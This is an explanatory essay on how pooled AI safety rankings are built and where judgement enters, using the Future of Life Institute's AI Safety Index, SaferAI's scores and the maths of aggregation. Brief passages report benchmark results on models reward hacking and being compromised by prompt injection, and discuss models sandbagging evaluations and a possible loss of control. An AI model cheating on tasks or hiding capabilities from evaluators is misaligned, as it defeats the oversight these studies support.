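# Ranking AI systems on safety by pooling stakeholder judgements

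## What a pooled safety ranking is and how it is built

A pooled safety ranking lists AI companies or AI models from safest to least safe. Its publisher makes it by combining many separate judgements from raters, the people whose grades or estimates enter the ranking. Each judgement concerns one criterion, a single dimension of safety such as how a company governs itself or how prepared it is for a catastrophic failure. Raters are usually a small part of a much wider group of stakeholders, which includes experts, developers, users, regulators and people exposed to the risk. All of these groups have some claim to be heard on what counts as safe.

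Six ratings of roughly this kind were in use in 2025 and 2026, and four of them are based on human grades. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts grade nine companies in six domains. SaferAI, a research non-profit, scores companies' policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports SaferAI's results for 12 companies on 65 criteria. Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard AI Lab Watch, last updated in September 2025, rates what leading companies do to avert catastrophe. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose.

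The other two are based on tests of the models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index in December. The index combines five evaluations of whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists each model's results on 17 benchmarks.

Grades and tests overlap more than this sorting suggests. The Future of Life Institute's experts read benchmark results as part of their evidence. Test-based ratings also depend on human judgement, but people exercise it before any model is tested. Industry partners helped Artificial Analysis pick the harms of most concern, and its formula gives more weight to a correct refusal than to a correct answer.

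### The table and its two merges

Each ranking is built from a table with three dimensions: systems, criteria and raters. Each cell holds the grade that one rater gave one system on one criterion. If seven experts each graded nine companies on six domains, they would fill 378 cells. A ranking has only one dimension, so the publisher removes the other two through two merges. Pooling merges the grades that different raters gave the same system on the same criterion. Combining merges a system's scores on the several criteria into one overall score, using weights that set how much of one criterion makes up for a loss on another.

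With averages for both merges, the overall score of a system *s* is

score(*s*) = Σ over criteria *c* of [ weight(*c*) × mean over raters *r* of grade(*s*, *c*, *r*) ], where the weights add up to 1.

A small invented example shows how much a pooled ranking depends on the choices made in building it. Three raters grade systems A, B and C from 0 to 10 on two criteria: handling of everyday harms and preparation for catastrophe.

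| System | Everyday harms (raters 1, 2, 3) | Mean | Catastrophe preparation (raters 1, 2, 3) | Mean | Overall, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 7 | 8 | 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 4.5 |
| B | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 5, 6, 4 | 5 | 5.5 |
| C | 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 9, 8, 1 | 6 | 5.0 |

With equal weights, the order is B, C, A. If the weight on everyday harms is *w* and the weight on catastrophe preparation is 1 − *w*, the overall scores are 1 + 7*w* for A, 5 + *w* for B and 6 − 2*w* for C. C comes first when *w* is below one third, B when it is between one third and two thirds, and A when it is above two thirds. Each system can therefore win without any rater changing a grade. This is possible because no system dominates another, meaning that none scores at least as well as another on both criteria and better on one. If A dominated B, no choice of weights could put B ahead.

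The ranking also depends on the pooling rule. Raters 1 and 2 would both put C first if they weighted their own grades equally. B wins on the averages only because rater 3 gave C a 1 for catastrophe preparation. If the median (the middle of the three grades) is used instead of the mean, C's score for catastrophe preparation rises from 6 to 8, its overall score rises from 5 to 6, and C ranks first.

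The order of the two merges makes no difference if the publisher uses means and all raters share the same weights. With medians, the order does matter. C scores 6 if the publisher pools and then combines, and 6.5 if it combines first. If raters hold different weights, a publisher who wants to respect them has to combine each rater's grades before pooling, because pooling leaves no individual grades to apply the weights to.

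The real tables are larger but are built the same way. SaferAI's covers 780 pairs of company and criterion, and Stelling and colleagues publish a score and the reasoning for each. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), an evidence sheet with fixed weights, shows on a small scale how scores are combined. Half of the score for classifying known risks depends on how well a company covers the risks in the literature, and half on whether it justifies what it leaves out. Anthropic scored 50% on coverage and 10% on justification, which average to 30%. A test-based rating usually has no panel grades to pool, but a publisher who wants a single number from several tests still has to combine their results.

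### Practices, behaviour and risk

Some of the six ratings cover a company's practices, meaning what it does, promises and publishes. Others cover a model's measured behaviour, meaning how it responds to a fixed set of test tasks. Risk, which is distinct from both, is the harm a system may cause in the world, with some probability and size.

SaferAI rates practices only from what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues note as a limitation that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. The Transparency Index covers one practice, disclosure. Wan and colleagues defend the focus on companies by arguing that most measurement in AI has gone into the technology, although companies make the decisions that shape it. Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan measure behaviour. The AI Safety Index mostly covers practices, with some behaviour in its Current Harms domain. None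 of the six estimates risk itself.

A good result on one of these need not carry over to the others. A model with good paperwork can still be easy for attackers to break. The trade publication eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business buyers that a strong score for governance or disclosure does not show how a model will resist attacks in a particular deployment. Conversely, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results better than they had expected, but the company still received an F for risk assessment, where it had given them little to assess.

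Safety tests measure different kinds of behaviour, so a single grade for a developer such as Google DeepMind would have to cover results from different tests and models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model processes. Attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Another Google DeepMind model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 62.8% on the test of reward hacking, which measures how often a model cheats to complete a task.

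The largest inference is from a model's behaviour to the risk it poses. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes a safety benchmark for chat models, says in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that a good grade indicates low risk relative to other available models within the hazards tested, not an absence of risk. A major omission from such a grade is the model's capability. A weak model that helps with every request about a weapon may add very little danger because its help is poor, while a very capable one that helps once in a hundred attempts could add a great deal, particularly if millions of people can try. Risk also depends on how people access the model. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without the separate filters that a hosting company might add, because it wants to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. The same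 model behind a well-run filter presumably poses a different risk.

A company can also take more precautions than its competitors and still build the riskiest systems. Anthropic has the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, but several of the institute's reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leaders, as racing towards AI that improves itself, at the risk of an irreversible loss of control.

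### Ordinal and cardinal scales

Both merges require arithmetic on grades, and whether that arithmetic makes sense depends on the scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the grades. A B is better than a C, but the scale does not define by how much, so the grades can be replaced with any numbers that keep their order. On a cardinal scale, the distances between grades are also meaningful. The step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, as with degrees of temperature, so the only changes allowed are to the unit and zero point, from *x* to *ax* + *b* with *a* positive.

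Changing the unit or zero point of a grading scale does not change which company has the higher average, but changing the gaps between grades can, even if their order stays the same. The usual American conversion, which the Future of Life Institute also uses, makes an A worth 4, B 3, C 2, D 1 and F 0. On two equally weighted criteria, a company with an A and an F averages 2.0 and beats a company with a C and a D, which averages 1.5. Suppose instead that an F is much worse than a D, and that the right values are 4, 3.5, 3, 2 and 0. The first company still averages 2.0, but the second now averages 2.5. Anyone who averages letter grades is therefore making an assumption about how bad an F is, even if unintentionally.

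Some percentages have a plain meaning as frequencies, such as Gray Swan's report that an agent cheated in 0.8% of runs. It is less clear that such a figure measures safety on a cardinal scale, since a fall from 2% to 1% may matter far more, or far less, than a fall from 62% to 61%. When people assign the scores, the meaning of a percentage depends on whether someone has defined the top of the scale. For SaferAI, 100% would be full marks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the best score was Anthropic's 34%. By contrast, a reader of the AI Lab Watch scorecard asked what 100%, 50% or 37% meant. Stein-Perlman had written in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Someone replied in the same discussion that the numbers were much better than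 nothing, which is probably right, but the size of the gap between 37% and 50% is still unclear.

Even with a cardinal scale on each criterion, combining the scores requires a weight, because a point for everyday harms and a point for catastrophe preparation have no common unit. The weight sets the exchange rate between them. In the invented case, a *w* of two thirds means that one extra point on everyday harms offsets the loss of two points on catastrophe preparation. This offsetting is called compensation, and an average places no limit on it anywhere on the scale.

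### Facts, meanings and priorities

Rater 3 gave system C a 1 for catastrophe preparation, while the others gave it 9 and 8. The scores could differ for at least three reasons, and a mean or median doesn't record which one applies.

Rater 3 may disagree about the facts. For example, C's developer may have published an emergency plan that rater 3 believes nobody there would follow. Better evidence could in principle settle such a dispute, but in AI safety it is often unavailable. Companies control what they disclose, and the Future of Life Institute says that it cannot verify their claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its reviewers also disagreed about how to judge companies with no public record on whistleblowing. Some saw little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation either. Tests help only partly, since a model might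 conceal a dangerous capability during an evaluation, which Stelling and colleagues discuss as "sandbagging". They also point out that some of the harms could be irreversible, which leaves little chance of learning from accidents as aviation did.

Raters may also agree on every fact but differ about what the criterion means. C deserves a 9 if "preparation" means having a plan, but perhaps a 1 if it means having shown that the plan works. Wan and colleagues call transparency "a nebulous concept", and "safety" is hardly more precise. If safety means never assisting harm, then a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe. Artificial Analysis avoids this result by also scoring answers to harmless requests. It leaves bias, manipulation and ideological preference out of its first edition because it considers the correct response in those areas a matter of judgement. This makes the remaining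 score easier to agree on but narrows its meaning. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that companies define dangerous capabilities so narrowly that they miss risks, including deaths, that are already real.

Finally, stakeholders may disagree about how much each risk matters. A parent whose child talks to a chatbot and a biosecurity specialist who worries about engineered pandemics could accept the same facts and definitions and still want very different values of *w*. More data about systems A, B and C would not resolve their disagreement. Gray Swan separates its measurements into catastrophic and general risks, so a reader can look at either group alone, whereas the overall grade in the AI Safety Index averages across domains and so applies the same weights for everyone.

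Differences of this last kind affect the individual grades as well as the weights used to combine the criteria, because most criteria are bundles of smaller ones. The Future of Life Institute, for example, lets each expert decide how much each indicator counts within a domain. If "catastrophe preparation" covers both a research programme and an emergency plan, rater 3 may have given a 1 because the plan is weak and rater 3 thinks the plan is nearly all that matters.

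## How an expert panel grades AI companies: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since November 2024. The latest, Summer 2026, appeared in July 2026. Its seven outside expert reviewers decide for themselves what matters most within each of the six domains, so the Index shows what expert discretion can add to a ranking and what it can hide.

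### From indicators to grades

Each domain consists of indicators, which are headings under which the institute's staff collect facts about a company. Summer 2026 has 37 of them.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities that a company has actually run, and outside checks on them |
| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark results, safeguards, privacy, safety incidents, military use |
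| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The published policy for managing catastrophic risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy, internal controls and research for AI that could match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, policy positions |

The Future of Life Institute chose the companies by looking at the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of models, as it stood on 11 April 2026, and at which companies were still investing in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which is probably why the French company Mistral joined the list. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

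The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it comes from the companies' own documents, such as the system cards they publish with new models. The staff add benchmark results, press reports and other organisations' research. On 20 April they emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered for the previous edition.

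The staff arrange this material in grading sheets that have a column for each company and contain facts but no scores. Reviewers grade only the domains that fit their expertise, and they give each company one overall letter grade in each domain. The grading standards are absolute, so all nine companies could get the same grade.

The institute then converts the letters to numbers on the American scale, in which a plus or minus moves a grade by about a third of a point, and takes two averages. If *R*(*d*) is the group of reviewers who graded domain *d*, the overall score of a company *s* is

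score(*s*) = 1/6 × Σ over domains *d* of [ mean over reviewers *r* in *R*(*d*) of grade(*s*, *d*, *r*) ].

Reviewers may not have equal influence on this score. If three people graded one domain and six graded another, each grade in the first would count for 1/18 of the overall score and each grade in the second for 1/36.

### The Summer 2026 grades

The grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's report. The last column shows the overall scores from the previous edition, Winter 2025.

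| Company | Risk Assess. | Current Harms | Safety Framew. | Exist. Safety | Govern. | Info. Sharing | Overall | Score | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | C | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | C | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 |
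| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | D− | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | D− | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | F | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | F | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | F | 0.33 | not graded |

The institute appears to round scores down when it converts them to letters. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 becomes a C. One sentence of the institute's report gives OpenAI a C+, which is probably a mistake. Because of the rounding, readers cannot calculate the exact scores from the letters. Anthropic's six letters average 2.55, for example, but its score is 2.66. Press accounts are even less reliable. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* swapped DeepSeek and Z.ai, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

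Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are well ahead of Meta, and the other five companies all score below 0.9. Some companies are nearly tied, such as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart in Z.ai's favour. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them could close that gap by raising Alibaba Cloud's grade there by a third of a letter. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, since the panel has only seven members.

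Existential Safety has the lowest grades of any domain. The reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy for controlling very advanced AI. They placed these companies above the rest only for their safety research and their support for outside researchers. Within a D+ in this domain, a fairly good research record therefore partly compensates for a missing plan, even before the institute averages any grades.

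### Changes since Winter 2025

Of the eight companies in both the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's Index, seven scored lower in the later edition, and their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. xAI's rank changed the most, falling from fourth to seventh. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and Alibaba Cloud rose from eighth to sixth even though its score fell. But only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in Winter 2025. Meta's score rose by 0.22, but its old score of 1.10 would also have put it fourth in Summer 2026, because xAI and Z.ai both dropped below it. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because of a 0.03-point drop in its score.

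It is hard to say how much of this reflects the companies' conduct, because the grading also changed. The institute added two indicators to Current Harms, one on how companies respond to major safety incidents and one on military use of their AI. Two of the eight Winter 2025 reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, left the panel, and Robert Trager joined it. The survey may also have affected the grades, since answering it is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. Meta answered in Summer 2026 but not in Winter 2025, and its grade in that domain rose from D− to D+. xAI did the opposite and fell from C to D. The survey can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek answered neither time and lost 0.55 points, slightly more than xAI. Asking the current panel to regrade some of the Winter 2025 sheets would help separate changes in the companies from changes in the grading.

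Another difficulty is that the grades for Safety Frameworks seem at odds with the finding that received the most attention. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakening of safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause development unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger levels. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. But Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B−, and Meta's rose from D+ to C−. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell.

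These grades may be defensible. The reviewers credited Anthropic with detailed definitions, thresholds and provisions for outside review, and Meta with strong threat modelling. They may have thought these gains outweighed the loss of a pledge to pause. But a reader who considers that pledge the most important part of a framework cannot find out how much the reviewers marked a company down for losing it.

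### Where judgement enters

The institute makes its first judgements when it chooses the indicators. One indicator under Information Sharing is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company that disclosed everything about its models could therefore lose credit in this domain for opposing the ban. The institute also prefers indicators for which public evidence exists, so it leaves out, for example, how well companies protect their model weights from theft, which they rarely disclose.

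The grades also depend on what the staff put on the grading sheets. In the sheet on biological and chemical risks, Anthropic's column lists five kinds of evaluation and describes how the company ran them, while the entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not Mentioned". Reviewers can tell from this which companies have published more, but not which have tested more in private. Anthropic's column covers Claude Opus 4.7, although the report's introduction discusses Mythos, a more capable Anthropic system, at length. The staff also supply background on Chinese regulation, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and several US state laws, and each reviewer decides how much to use it.

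Each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators within a domain and reports a single letter grade, and nobody else sees the weights. In Current Harms, four of the nine indicators are sets of benchmark results. A reviewer who weights all nine equally would base 44% of the grade on benchmarks, but one who thinks benchmarks test only basic functionality, as the panel's comments suggest some reviewers do, would look first at lawsuits and deaths.

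The grading of military use illustrates this discretion. The institute says several companies have dropped earlier bans on military work, and describes xAI as committed to military deployment "without ideological constraints". Yet it notes that the reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic, which still got the highest grade in the domain. They may have considered it for the other companies without writing it down, but the published grades don't show whether they did.

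Between domains the weights are visible and equal, which is also a choice. The domains contain between four and ten indicators. For a reviewer who weights indicators evenly, each one in Existential Safety makes up 1/24 of the overall score, and each one in Information Sharing 1/60. Support for outside safety research thus counts two and a half times as much as reporting serious incidents to governments. It seems unlikely that anyone chose this ratio on purpose. (Whether other domain weights would change the order of the companies is a separate matter, for a later section.)

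The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, which may make it easier for academics to give low grades to companies they have to deal with. But outsiders cannot tell whether every reviewer gave a company a C or whether the C averages A's and F's, and they cannot check whether one unusually severe reviewer changed a company's rank.

### The institute's caveats and Mistral's objection

The Future of Life Institute is fairly open about its method's weaknesses. It cannot verify what companies report, and it expects its focus on documents to undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. It thinks the Current Harms domain probably understates real harm, because benchmarks and documented incidents miss effects on education, the concentration of power and environmental costs. It also acknowledges a tension between letting experts set their own weights and keeping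 grades consistent across reviewers and domains.

Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, a French report from the news agency AFP, describes a more basic complaint from Mistral, which came last. The company argued that the evaluation was designed for closed models and penalises open-weight ones, which customers can modify. It said businesses that use open-weight models decide how to configure and deploy them, and can build the safety controls they need. Mistral also said it complies with the EU's AI Act. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that the company had not even answered the survey.

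The objection is partly valid for some indicators. One covers protections that stop users from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training). A company can control this if it provides access only through its own service, but it largely loses that control if it publishes the model's weights. Another covers disclosure of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a deployed model, which customers often write themselves when they download a model. The Future of Life Institute has accepted that its standards can fit some companies badly. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) warns that norms such as self-governance and information-sharing are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies have less reason to rely on self-governance because the state already regulates them.

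Most of Mistral's low grades, however, have little to do with open weights. A company that releases open-weight models can still publish a safety framework, a whistleblowing policy or a strategy for very advanced AI. Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among six companies that committed at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publishing a safety framework but had not done so, and the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral in mid-2026. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also publish many open-weight models, and all three scored higher than Mistral. Open weights arguably call for more care before release, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Any controls that business customers add would not stop someone else from downloading the model and misusing it.

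A fairer treatment of open-weight models might lift Mistral off the bottom of the table, but it probably would not give it a passing grade. Mistral would need 0.84 more grade points in total across the six domains to catch DeepSeek, which is slightly less than a one-letter improvement in a single domain. It would need about 2.2 points in total to avoid an overall F.

### Scoring by fixed rules

SaferAI instead sets its scoring standards before it starts grading. For each of 65 criteria, Stelling and colleagues wrote a checklist of what a company's framework should contain. The checklist for risk tolerance, for instance, includes the maximum risk that the company will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks. They then scored each criterion at one of seven defined levels: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A score of 10% means that the framework barely acknowledges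 the point, and 50% means that it covers the point moderately well but with important gaps. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the four dimensions, and a second did so for the fourth, risk governance. Two others then checked that similar passages had received similar scores. The four dimensions have equal weight, and each is divided into smaller items with their own weights.

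The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet of July 2025 also shows how such weights multiply from one level to the next. Risk identification made up 25% of the total, and the search for unknown risks made up 20% of that, so it was worth 5% overall. OpenAI scored 3% on that search, which added 0.15 percentage points to its total. Classifying known risks was worth twice as much, at 10% overall. A reader who thinks unknown risks matter more can identify the exact weight they disagree with, change it and recalculate the result.

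Scores this detailed also allow calculations that the Index's letter grades for each domain do not. Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and calculated that a company with all of its competitors' best practices would reach 51%, against a median of 18%. This helps answer companies that call higher standards unrealistic.

The Index's Safety Frameworks domain allows a rough comparison of the two methods, because its four indicators follow SaferAI's four dimensions while its reviewers grade at their own discretion. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ in this domain and Meta a D+. SaferAI's results, published at about the same time, had Anthropic at 34%, OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Meta was a full letter grade below Google DeepMind in the Index but one percentage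 point above it in SaferAI's ratings.

Stelling and colleagues attribute a similar difference from the Index as a whole to their narrower focus on explicit commitments. They found that Meta had committed more clearly to modelling risks and monitoring its systems after release, while Google DeepMind used more discretionary wording. This seems partly right, but the Safety Frameworks domain is also about frameworks, so some of the gap probably comes from the reviewers' discretion. The reviewers may have drawn on what they knew of the two companies, or have thought Meta's commitments badly designed. The Winter 2025 edition criticised Meta for setting the trigger for its safety measures too high.

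SaferAI's checklist cannot detect a flaw of that kind. Stelling and colleagues describe almost the same limitation in their own method: a company can score well for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous capability in time. They also take commitments at face value, although xAI promised to share its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Unlike a scorer following the checklist, an expert who knows this can lower a grade. Fixed rules also adapt slowly to new problems, and companies can learn to write documents that satisfy them.

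Fixed rules do not remove judgement either. SaferAI set its weights according to its own view of what matters for risk management, and Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. The rules also change between editions. *Towards quantitative AI risk management* presented an earlier SaferAI system that graded companies out of 5. Besides frameworks, that system covered system cards and research papers, which the current one leaves out, so their results are not comparable. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses this, and because each score comes with a quotation and a reason, outsiders can check whether it was generous, which they could not do with a confidential letter grade.

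The grading rubric that Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed falls somewhere between the two. It fixes the questions and the meaning of the grades but leaves the grading to experts. Its seven criteria fall into three categories:

- Effectiveness covers credibility (whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it) and robustness (whether it allows for uncertainty and failure).
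- Adherence covers feasibility, compliance, and the power and resources of the people who carry the framework out.
- Assurance covers transparency and external scrutiny.

Twenty-one indicators describe these seven criteria in more detail, but experts grade only the criteria. Grades run from A to F, including E. Each grade has a written definition based partly on whether the company's effort is proportionate to the stakes, so the same document could deserve a lower grade once AI systems become more dangerous.

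Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways of using the rubric. The cheapest is a survey, ideally of more than 20 experts. In a Delphi study, experts would grade, discuss their reasons and then be able to change their grades. An audit would give graders access to confidential information, which would help them check unverified claims, but only if the company cooperated. The paper's illustration uses hypothetical frameworks, so it doesn't show how consistently real experts would apply the definitions.

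Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, mainly because the criteria are unlikely to matter equally. They argue that a framework with F's for credibility and robustness and A's for everything else would not be praiseworthy. On the Index's scale, an equal average of those seven grades would be 2.86, a B−, which is higher than any company's overall score in Summer 2026. Since readers will probably average the grades anyway, a footnote suggests a possible formula, which multiplies each category's score by a weight and then multiplies the three results together. High scores in the other categories then can't make up for a zero in effectiveness, because the product would be zero. But the weights don't affect the ranking, since they multiply every company's score by the same constant. To make effectiveness count for more, the weights would have to be exponents.

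## Whose judgements are counted and how far they differ

All the ratings described so far depend on the judgement of a few people, who either grade companies directly or write a checklist. Which people a publisher should choose depends on why it is pooling their judgements. It may want to estimate a fact, such as whether a company's safeguards would hold, or to reach a settlement between people who want different things from AI and have to share one result. These two purposes call for different raters and for different ways of handling a rater who disagrees with everyone else.

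### Pooling as an estimate

If a pooled grade is an estimate, each rater is right or wrong to some degree. The best-known argument for asking many raters is the jury theorem of the French mathematician Condorcet, published in 1785. An odd number *n* of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. The probability that the majority is right is then

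P(*n*) = Σ from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n* of [ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) ],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. This probability rises with *n* and approaches 1. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of seven is right 71% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each person is right only 40% of the time, however, a majority of seven is right just 29% of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

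An expert panel on AI safety may well fail the independence condition. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index all read the same grading sheets, which rely heavily on the companies' own documents. Suppose these documents are sound in three cases out of four, and each reviewer then judges correctly 70% of the time. In the fourth case the documents are misleading, and each reviewer is right only 30% of the time. A single reviewer is right 60% of the time overall. The majority of 101 reviewers is right about 75% of the time, instead of the 98% expected if their judgements were independent. Adding more reviewers would not help, because the majority is nearly always wrong when the documents are misleading. A reviewer with a different source of information, such as a former employee, could be worth more than dozens of additional readers of the same sheet.

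On this reading, accurate raters should also count for more. If errors are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives each vote a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Someone who is right 90% of the time then outvotes five people who are each right 60% of the time. The rule requires an estimate of each rater's accuracy, which is hard to get when nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. (A later section covers weighting experts by their answers to questions that can be checked.)

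### Pooling as a settlement

When people disagree only about priorities, like the parent and the biosecurity specialist in the first section, neither is more accurate, so accuracy is no reason to give either more weight. If the pooled judgement is a settlement between them, each affected person has a claim to an equal say, as in an election. Dropping an outlying rater may improve an estimate, but in a settlement it takes away that person's vote. The group with a claim is very large, since a catastrophe could harm people who have never used an AI system.

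The case for asking lay people is often both that they would improve the estimates and that they should have a say. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) argue that lay people know how harms arise in settings that experts rarely see, and that policy should match democratic expectations. In their study, one group of lay people read short stories about harms from AI in the media and proposed who should do what about them. A second group then rated how much they agreed with each proposal and how much priority it should have.

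Experts still decided much of what the lay people could consider. The researchers chose ten types of harm using scores from earlier work, weighting severity at 0.4 and three other measures at 0.2 each. A policy specialist among the researchers then replaced three of the ten with harms that seemed easier to address through policy. This may have made the results more useful to policymakers, but people whose main concern is missing from the list benefit less from having an equal vote.

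A safety rating usually needs both kinds of judgement. In the invented case from the first section, specialists should judge whether system C's emergency plan would work, while everyone exposed to either kind of harm should have a say in the weights. A publisher could therefore take the grades from experts and the weights from a much broader group. This would work best with narrow criteria, since experts' own priorities affect their grades on broad ones.

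### Asking the public about priorities

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an early attempt to ask the public. In June 2023 this US non-profit recruited a sample of 1,000 Americans that matched the census on age, gender, income and region. Participants saw pairs of statements about what would make AI safe for the public and voted for one statement in each pair. The pool held 136 statements, 92 from the project's staff and 44 from participants. Each statement's score depended on how often it won and lost.

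The top statement, with a score of 67, was that people should understand AI systems fully and not rely too much on something they don't understand. The lowest-ranked statement was that regulations should be removed. When the staff sorted the statements into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores. Misuse came fourth, the highest of the categories about a specific kind of risk. "Advanced AI", which includes systems taking over, came sixth.

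A publisher could not turn these results directly into weights. The votes show which statements people preferred but not how much of one concern they would give up for another. Vague statements probably also had an advantage, since few people would vote against the fourth-placed statement, about using AI "to help (not hurt) people". Participants may also have favoured oversight because they expected it to reduce every other risk, in which case their votes partly reflect a belief about facts.

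The staff had some influence too. All the top five statements came from participants, which suggests that the staff's own list missed some concerns or worded them badly. The staff also removed statements they could not act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. Removing it was reasonable if the aim was to find useful tests for AI models, but it left people who held that view with no way to express it. The results are more than three years old, and public priorities may have changed.

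### Measuring disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of how far raters agree. It compares the disagreement between them with the amount expected by chance:

α = 1 − *D*o / *D*e.

For numerical grades with no gaps in the table, *D*o is the average squared difference between two grades given to the same system, and *D*e is the average squared difference between any two grades in the table. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement. At 0, two grades for the same system are no closer than two grades picked at random, and below 0 they are further apart. By convention, 0.8 or more is good, and results below 0.67 are too unreliable to support conclusions.

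In the invented case, the three raters' grades for everyday harms give a *D*o of 1.33 and a *D*e of 7, so alpha is 0.81. For catastrophe preparation, *D*o is 14 and *D*e is 21, so alpha is 0.33. Most of that difference comes from the 1 that rater 3 gave system C. If rater 3 had given it a 7, alpha would be 0.90. Alpha also depends on how much the systems differ. If nine companies all deserve a grade of about C, *D*e is small, and even minor differences between raters produce a low alpha.

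In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans of varied age, gender and ethnicity rate the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They counted a rating as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of the detailed questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. They excluded 19 raters for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast. Of the remaining ratings, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

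*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.24 for the DICES ratings. This figure appears to include the 19 rejected raters, so carelessness may explain some of the disagreement.

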